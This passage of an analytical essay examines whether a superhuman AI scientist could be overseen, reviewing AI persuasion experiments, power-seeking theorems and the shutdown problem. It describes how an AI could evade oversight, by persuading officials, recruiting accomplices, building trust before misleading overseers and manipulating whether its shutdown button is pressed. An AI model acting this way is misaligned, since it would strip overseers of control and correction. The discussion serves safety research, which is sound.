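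A research strategy has no such checker. To grade two papers by AI agents, Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had already spent months on the same questions, and the reviews took them days. Ordinary reviewers do worse. In an experiment that Kirgis and colleagues describe, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. People wrote all of those papers, about problems that people understood. If a system better than every human scientist proposed a strategy, no reviewer would already know a good answer.

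Many scientific results are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a strategy. Engineers can measure whether a new battery holds more charge without understanding its chemistry, but that measurement won't reveal a defect that starts fires after three years. It is much easier to test whether an invention does what its designer promised than to rule out other effects.

Safety assessments are among the hardest results to check, because "this system is safe" is a claim about everything the system might do, including in situations that nobody has tested. Some parts of the claim can be stated precisely enough for a computer to prove them, such as that a program never makes a certain kind of error. But the question of what a system would do with more power has no formal statement, so a computer can't check it this way. A year without incidents wouldn't settle the question either,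 because an unsafe system that was waiting for an opportunity would also cause none.

If developers let an AI with superhuman scientific ability direct AI research, they would have to accept many of its plans and safety assessments partly on trust, or rely on methods for supervising work that is hard to check. If the AI were also better than any human at persuasion, it could make a bad plan sound as convincing as a good one.

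## What superhuman persuasion would add

Every safeguard on an AI system depends on people at some point. Software can stop a system from spending more than $1,000 a day, but people set that limit and can raise it. An alarm is useful only if the person who hears it acts. If a system could change these people's minds, they would remove the safeguards themselves and the system would not have to break them.

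Scientific ability gives power mainly through things that somebody has to build, such as drugs or computer chips. Persuasion works on people who already have power, and a conversation takes only minutes. But persuasion involves several abilities, and researchers have measured some far better than others.

### Three kinds of influence

Warnings about persuasive AI concern at least three kinds of influence:

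- Moving average opinion means shifting the views of a large group, usually by a few points.
- Changing a costly decision means getting people to do something that costs them money, time or perhaps a job.
- Winning over a particular forewarned person means getting one chosen individual, who knows what the system is trying to do, to agree nearly every time.

An AI that shifted average opinion could slowly weaken human control by changing which laws voters support. To get out of a confined server, however, it would need help from a few particular people, such as the head of a data centre. An advertisement can make a company rich by convincing one viewer in a hundred, but that success rate is little use when a specific person has to be convinced.

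The word "superpersuasion" is just as ambiguous. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter about AI research, uses it as a heading for the finding that AI can out-persuade human experts. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes a much stronger ability, to "reliably convince most humans of any viewpoint within a single conversation". Even the best human persuaders fail with most people who disagree with them, so a system could beat them all and still fail often. The system in the public claim meets Clark's standard but need not meet the stronger one.

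### Average opinion

The finding Clark describes comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford University and the London School of Economics. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political.

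| Persuaders | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In later coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

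The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Among both humans and AI systems, those who made more claims changed more minds.

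Overseers could therefore take away much of this advantage by limiting how much a system writes and how quickly. But the limit would make complicated work harder to check, because checking it requires detail. The limit might also fail against a future system that chose its words better than any human, since the systems in the experiment were only about as persuasive as a coached debater once they had to write like one.

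An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, examined what makes AI persuasive. It used 19 models to argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, identical except for their later training, differed in effect by 3.5 points. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

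The extra persuasion came with less accuracy. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

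People are poor at noticing the errors. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the other person felt the persuader had lied. An overseer's sense that a system is honest would therefore be a weak safeguard. Checking the facts would be better, but checking 37 claims takes much longer than the median conversation, which lasted 14 minutes.

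The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Fading matters less for decisions that people can't take back. If an AI system persuades someone to hand over a password, it can use the password before they change their mind.

By Clark's standard, AI achieved superpersuasion in text by 2026, and people can still switch these systems off. This suggests that a system can be more persuasive than any human and still be controlled, but the evidence is weak because the systems were arguing about British policy, not their own shutdown.

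### Costly decisions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, which takes more commitment than moving a slider on a survey. A short conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

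In the conversations, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing people's views but the worst of eight for getting them to sign. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. If the same is true inside an AI company, it would be easier for an AI system to get help from an employee who already thinks the safety rules are excessive than to convert one who believes in them.

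The results were similar when small amounts of money were at stake. In the last of the four experiments on expert persuaders, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. When participants got another £1 four and a half months later, neither the human nor the AI conversations had a detectable effect on what they gave.

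In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers, so being misled cost them money. They also paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers toward assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human. When the assigned answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, but Claude's figure was still about 10 points higher than the humans'.

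Shopping choices seem easier to influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 22 to 61 percent of people picked a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. However, picking the wrong book has only minor consequences.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also tested decisions about finance and health in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and some tasks had participants commit money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is a problem for overseers who hope to detect dangerous persuasion by scanning conversations for such tactics.

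People had little to lose in all these cases. Someone who gives an extra 21 pence to charity after talking to an AI might still refuse to risk a job or a prison sentence for it. Evidence on decisions where people have a lot to lose is likely to stay limited because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause their participants real harm.

### A particular person who has been warned

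People overseeing an advanced system would presumably know that it might try to manipulate them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how much a warning helps. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI system, and some of them first read a short notice that such systems can have motives of their own and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in their opinions by about 48 percent. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

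A warning of a few sentences on a screen is a minimal defence, and trained overseers could presumably do better. But participants who had just read that the system might be trying to manipulate them were still swayed.

The experiment does not show how often an AI could win over one chosen person. People moved by about 8 points out of 100 without a warning and about 4 with one. An average of 4 points could mean that everybody moved 4 points or that only one person in 25 moved, from 0 to 100. Someone guarding a dangerous system has to say yes or no, and a guard who becomes 4 points more sympathetic will usually still say no.

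The contest with expert persuaders comes a little closer. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's result is impressive but far from reliable, and these people had no duty to resist.

Researchers have therefore measured shifts in average opinion well and low-stakes decisions fairly well. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can reliably win over a particular, forewarned person on an important decision. An AI would probably need that kind of influence to escape confinement.

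### One official or three

How dangerous a persuasive system would be also depends on how many people it has to convince. Suppose ten officials oversee a system that has a 5 percent chance of persuading each of them to give it internet access, and each decides independently. The 5 percent is invented, since nobody knows the real figure.

If any one official can grant access, the system fails only if all ten refuse. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the system has about a 40 percent chance of success. If three named officials must all agree, its chance of success is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Requiring three signatures makes the system more than 3,000 times less likely to succeed, without making any official harder to persuade.

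The rule has to name the three officials. If any three of the ten are enough, the system can try all ten, and its chance of success rises to about 1 in 87.

Independence is the weak point in this calculation. The officials might all read the same report or share the same blind spot. In the extreme case, there is a 5 percent chance that the system finds an argument that works on everybody, and otherwise it persuades nobody. Each official is exactly as persuadable as before, but both results change:

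| How the officials' decisions are related | Any one of ten is enough | Three named officials must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 percent | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 percent chance of an argument that works on everybody, otherwise independent | 34 percent | About 1 in 100 |
| An argument works on everybody or on nobody | 5 percent | 1 in 20 |

If the officials share a weakness, the risk falls when persuading one of them is enough, because trying ten people is no better than trying one. But requiring three signatures loses nearly all its value. Even a 1 percent chance that the system finds an argument that persuades every official makes the three-signature rule about 80 times riskier than it looked. If the system were certain to find such an argument, both risks would be 100 percent, and adding more officials would not help.

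The experiments give some reason to worry that people share weaknesses to persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders held on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and arguments tailored to individuals worked hardly any better than general ones. The same arguments apparently tend to persuade different people. No argument came close to working on everybody, though, and an average shift of 13 points doesn't suggest that any argument would.

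Overseers can make their decisions more independent by getting their information from different sources, deciding before they talk to one another, and keeping at least one official from talking to the system. A second AI system could argue the other side, although it might share the faults of the first.

Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of success. If each attempt to get three signatures had a 1 in 8,000 chance of working, a system that made a thousand independent attempts would have about a 12 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt might alert the officials, so it would be important for them to report it.

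### Is there a ceiling?

Several findings suggest that persuasion has a ceiling well below mind control. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' results imply that even a hundredfold increase in training computing power would make AI only about 3 points more persuasive, and they note that influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. People also have to pay attention to a message to be persuaded by it. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that a future in which AI persuasion skews election results "isn't even close".

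Others expect AI to get past such limits through long relationships, personal data and scale.

The best test of persuasion over a long relationship with a chatbot lasted twelve weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. After four weeks of getting to know it, some users got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

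The hidden arguments rarely came up. Four in ten users never encountered one, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings. Users whose conversations offered more openings encountered more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Although the chatbot was subtle, its users were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

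This is good evidence against secret mass persuasion by an otherwise ordinary chatbot, but weaker evidence that an AI couldn't persuade its overseers. The chatbot could mention its subject only in passing, in about 54 words per conversation. Someone who supervises an AI system talks with it about AI all day, so the system could bring up its own permissions without seeming to change the subject.

Familiarity seems to build trust. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI system about their relationships on five consecutive days. How close the participants felt to the system depended more on repeated conversations than on whether it knew anything about them. But trust can also fade. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while the human persuaders did not.

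Claude was at a disadvantage in that quiz, because it had to push the wrong answer about half the time and people could learn not to rely on it. A system with a long-term plan could give honest, excellent advice for a year and then mislead its overseers once. Nobody has run an experiment like that. A superhuman scientist would be especially well placed to build trust this way, because its advice would usually be right.

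Personal data has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive. In the *Science* study, giving the models information about the people they were talking to increased the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. But this information was basic, such as age, party and a short explanation of the person's views. An assistant that had read ten years of somebody's email might have information about debts, grudges and fears that surveys don't cover.

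The case that scale would matter is stronger. An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, and Velez and colleagues point out that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. For control, scale may matter more because it would help a system find accomplices. If a system has only a 0.5 percent chance of persuading any one person to rent a server for it, and it asks a thousand people independently, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99 percent. Limits on how far the average person can be persuaded would hardly affect this, because the system needs only the least resistant person in a thousand. Most of those people would have nothing useful to offer, and each request would risk exposing the plan, so this works better for renting servers than for getting past the few people who guard a data centre.

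Besides arguing, a system could change a person's decision by offering something they want. A system better than every human scientist could offer an official money from its inventions or a treatment for a dying relative, and the official might accept without believing anything the system said about itself. The persuasion experiments do not include such offers.

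## Whether such a system would seek power

A system that could get past its overseers endangers them only if something leads it to try. People who expect it to try argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a system with almost any goal would have a reason to take power from people, even if it didn't hate them. Two ideas support this argument: orthogonality, which is about a system's goals, and instrumental convergence, which is about the means of achieving them.

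### Strange goals and common means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Two chess programs can share the goal of winning even if one plays far better, and a brilliant machine could likewise have the final goal of counting grains of sand. A machine need not care about fairness or its reputation. People expect intelligent beings to care about such things because humans, who belong to a social species, do.

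The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the thesis as a claim about possibility, then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom's later list of such intermediate goals includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, developing technology and gaining resources. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) retells Omohundro's example of a computer whose only goal is to play chess as well as possible. It could work out that more computing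 power would help, and then that it needs a secure supply of electricity. Eventually it might conclude that the safest plan is to take all the electricity for itself.

Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many, if not all, of the items on such lists are forms of power. A system must exist to have any power, and money or knowledge increases what it can do. Much of the debate is therefore about whether AI systems would seek power in general.

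### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to settle this question with mathematics. It uses a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent to another state with a known probability. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The agent always knows which state it is in and never makes a mistake.

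Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there.
- γ, the Greek letter gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onward, with later rewards counting for less.
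- E is the average over many possible reward functions.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose that shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among three. A random number generator gives each of the four outcomes a reward between 0 and 1, independently and from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to get the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. Staying on is usually best because it offers more outcomes, even though nobody has given the system a wish to survive. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 percent of the time.

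The system also has more power if it stays on. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely, its power after shutdown is 1/2, the average of a single random reward. If it stays on, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

The theorems don't require random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and staying on is best in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can settle in at least one state other than shutdown, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up shut down. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

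They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), relaxes the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake. It covers many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) applies the theory to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

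The figure of 3/4 also depends on how one counts outcomes. The table shows the figure under other descriptions of the same choice.

| Description of the choice | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Shutdown gives one outcome, and staying on gives a choice of three | 75 percent |
| The three outcomes of staying on differ only in details that never affect the reward | 50 percent |
| The system can also choose among three ways of shutting down, such as finishing a report first | 50 percent |
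| Shutdown leads to one of very many futures, and the system can't choose which | About 88 percent |

In the last case, the value of shutting down is the average of many random rewards, which is close to the middle of the range. Shutting down is best only if all three other outcomes fall below the middle, and the chance of that is about 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. None of these descriptions is correct for every system, so nobody can count a real AI system's options to work out the chance that it would resist shutdown.

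A more basic problem is that training does not pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage power-seeking. Training could make power-seeking more or less likely than it would be with a random goal. A system whose goal is to make as many discoveries as possible has a reason to stay on, because it can't discover anything after shutdown, while one whose goal is to answer the present question has no such reason once it has answered.

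### From useful to likely

Bostrom infers that because power would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources first.

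Gallow then tests instrumental convergence on terms that favour its supporters. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, and grants that Sia has desires and that they are a random sample of all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are more certain.
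- In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
- Sia is more likely to make choices that allow more choices later.

The figure of 3/4 comes from the third bias. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. With four prizes, Sia takes the first only if it is the best by Sia's standards, and otherwise waits.

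However, the bias towards keeping options open doesn't always favour survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again after surviving. Random desires will often lead Sia to play, because playing makes more choices possible. This game is contrived, since in ordinary life survival usually allows more choices. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

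Gallow doesn't dispute orthogonality but rejects most of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Two of the three biases, toward keeping present desires and toward having more choices later, could still matter for control, because correcting a system may mean changing its goals, and shutting it down removes its later choices.

Tarsney defends more of the thesis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and may accept some risk to get it.

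Real choices are rarely so easy to compare. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

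- An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster is certain to be satisfied in A, but has only a 5/6 chance in B.
- An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in A and a 1/2 chance in B.

Which position is more useful depends on the agent's goals, and the point of instrumental convergence was to make predictions without knowing them.

Absolute power is an exception. Whatever an agent's goal, no position is better than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty, and coming close to that ability is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than that of agents that face many strong rivals.

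A system's motive to seize power depends partly on its ability to succeed. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.3. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30 percent. If it values cooperation at 0.9, the chance has to be above 90 percent. A system that has never tried to seize power may have goals that rule it out, or it may only have had poor odds. Superhuman skill at science and persuasion would probably improve those odds.

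An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so the argument still depends on the system's goals conflicting with people's. Tarsney doesn't try to show that they would conflict, or that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

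### How much power

A system might seek some power without seeking all of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue it.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in a catastrophic way.

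Only the third claim leads to disaster, and it is much stronger than the others. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals could likewise have a use for more computers without harming anyone to get them.

Supporters of the third claim usually reply that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not dangerous. He argues that many examples of badly wrong goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, while more capable systems train on a much wider range of situations and understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o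 to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it replied that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research, because that would cause unnecessary harm.

That answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what a system would do. A system that surpassed everyone at persuasion could presumably give the right answer whatever its goals were. Experiments on how trained models behave are a better test. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments have not established the third claim, so it might still be true.

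### Whether intelligence would improve the goals

A system clever enough to escape control might also be clever enough to see that its goals were bad. Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the standard argument, that superintelligence would be out of control and that intelligence can go with any goal, but they deny that the two can be combined. They argue that the first premise is about general intelligence of the human kind, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans can also ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

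Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligent version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A system that can't look beyond the board, such as the real AlphaGo, only plays Go. To be a threat, AlphaGo+++ would have to look beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that dominating the world would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

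But a system could have the second thought without acting on it, just as a fraudster may be able to explain why fraud is wrong. A superhuman persuader would need to understand moral arguments in detail, because people respond to them, and it could use them on others without changing its own goals. Müller and Cannon reply that anyone who relies on this possibility must show that real moral insight can exist without any motivation to act on it.

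Even sincere reflection might not make a system safe, since its conclusions could depend on the values it started with. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though it might not harm anyone as a result. Their objection weakens the inference that, because intelligence and goals can vary independently, a brilliant machine would keep a foolish goal, but such a machine still might. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly.

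A system might also abandon a goal without any reflection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not forbid this. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. In their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

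A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objects that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still has the goal of a blue wall and knows that her decision will prevent it. Southan replies that the failure doesn't matter in a future where she no longer has that goal.

Part of the disagreement is about how an agent evaluates the future. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal, as Gallow's Sia does, has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then might do better to switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Another participant expects developers to build the first kind of agent, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't.

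Southan says he is disputing only a narrow claim. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. His argument also doesn't apply to the rest of Bostrom's list, including staying in operation and gaining resources. A system that dropped its goals easily might be easier to correct, but its overseers couldn't rely on it to keep good goals.

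### Tools and agents

The arguments for power-seeking apply only to systems that pursue goals, so Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits the hypothesis to strategic agents that plan. Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that Sia has desires, and thinks it fair to ask why a machine couldn't write emails or direct air traffic without wanting anything. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum post, adds that agents differ in how rational they are and how complex their picture of the world is.

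How long a goal lasts matters especially for control. A system whose goal is to prove one theorem loses nothing if people shut it down afterwards, but one whose goal is to advance mathematics could lose centuries of work. Both might produce the same proof, so people cannot tell from a system's success at science which kind of goal it has.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's models helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and nothing like this happened. Those models could not have taken over the planet, so this is weak evidence about the motives of a more capable system. But it does show that solving even a famously hard problem does not require seeking unlimited computing power.

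Long research projects seem more likely to require lasting goals, but those goals need not be inside the AI system. People could keep a written plan, ask the system for the next experiment, and start a fresh session when the results came in. The project would last for years even if no session lasted more than an hour. But people would have to carry over everything important between sessions, including the hunches and half-finished ideas a human scientist remembers. This would tempt developers to give the system a lasting memory and let it manage the work itself.

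Developers would also have reason to train such a system to persist. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious aims within hours, and a developer trying to fix this would reward agents for continuing when they met obstacles. Such training might teach a system to try another experiment when one fails, but also to treat a person who wants to stop the project as another obstacle. The outcome would depend on what else the developer rewarded and on any designs meant to make the system accept shutdown.

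Persuasion requires less persistence. A system can change someone's mind in a few minutes with a goal that ends when the conversation does, and that task gives it no reason to keep itself running afterward. To win someone's trust over a year, the system has to remember the person and choose its words for their effect months later. A system trained only on single conversations might be more persuasive in them than any human and still have no long-term aims.

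Tarsney considers it an open question whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he expects people to build agents anyway, because AI that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour. Turning a tool into an agent can be simple. For example, a user gives a language model an objective, the model writes a plan, and ordinary software carries out each action and returns the result to the model.

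## Whether it would accept correction and shutdown

A system that has something to gain from power also has something to lose if people switch it off. But designers have some say over its goals, so they could try to build a system that would let people switch it off even when it could stop them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for a system that does at least four things:

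- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Corrigibility is a disposition, so it isn't control in the strict sense. It matters most for systems that people could not stop by force.

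### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues study the simplest case, a system with a shutdown button. The system should do its job well, shut down when somebody presses the button, and neither prevent nor cause the pressing. Any system it builds should obey the button too. A simple program can easily meet these conditions, but they become hard to meet once a system can work out that it will achieve more if it keeps running, and can find ways to avoid shutdown, such as disabling the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a copy without a button.

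Rewarding the system for shutting down when somebody presses the button is an obvious fix, but Soares and colleagues prove that it gives the system a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and to cause it if the reward is too large. Suppose a system earns 10 points for its work if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will. The system can reassure its programmers, which cuts that chance to 10 percent, or alarm them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either takes effort that lowers the value of its work to 9 points. The table shows how many points it can expect on average.

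| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

In this example, the system leaves its programmers alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25 points. If influencing them took only 0.1 points of effort, the range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. A superhuman persuader could influence people with very little effort, so its designers would have to set the reward almost exactly right and reset it whenever the system's prospects changed.

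Penalizing manipulation gives the system a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the designers' definition of manipulation doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if one expects the search to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

A more sophisticated method, which Soares and colleagues adapted from one by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, automatically adjusts the reward so that shutdown always gives the system exactly the reward it expects if nobody presses the button. The system then won't sacrifice any reward to influence whether the button is pressed. But it also won't sacrifice any to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button. If it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't spend a minute making the cranes stop when people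 shut it down. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but can still lead a system to take bad gambles.

The adapted version can also reward odd behaviour. Suppose the system earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the system expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 points too. A system that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that somebody would shut it down. A more capable system would have more ways to get its button pressed, and would probably build more machines.

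Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, propose giving a system shutdown as its final goal, so that it does useful work only as a means to being shut down. If it escaped its overseers, it might switch itself off. It might also manipulate or alarm people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design can overcome this danger. The design also requires the assigned work, such as curing a disease, to be the system's easiest route to shutdown, and a superhuman persuader might find it much easier to talk somebody into shutting it down.

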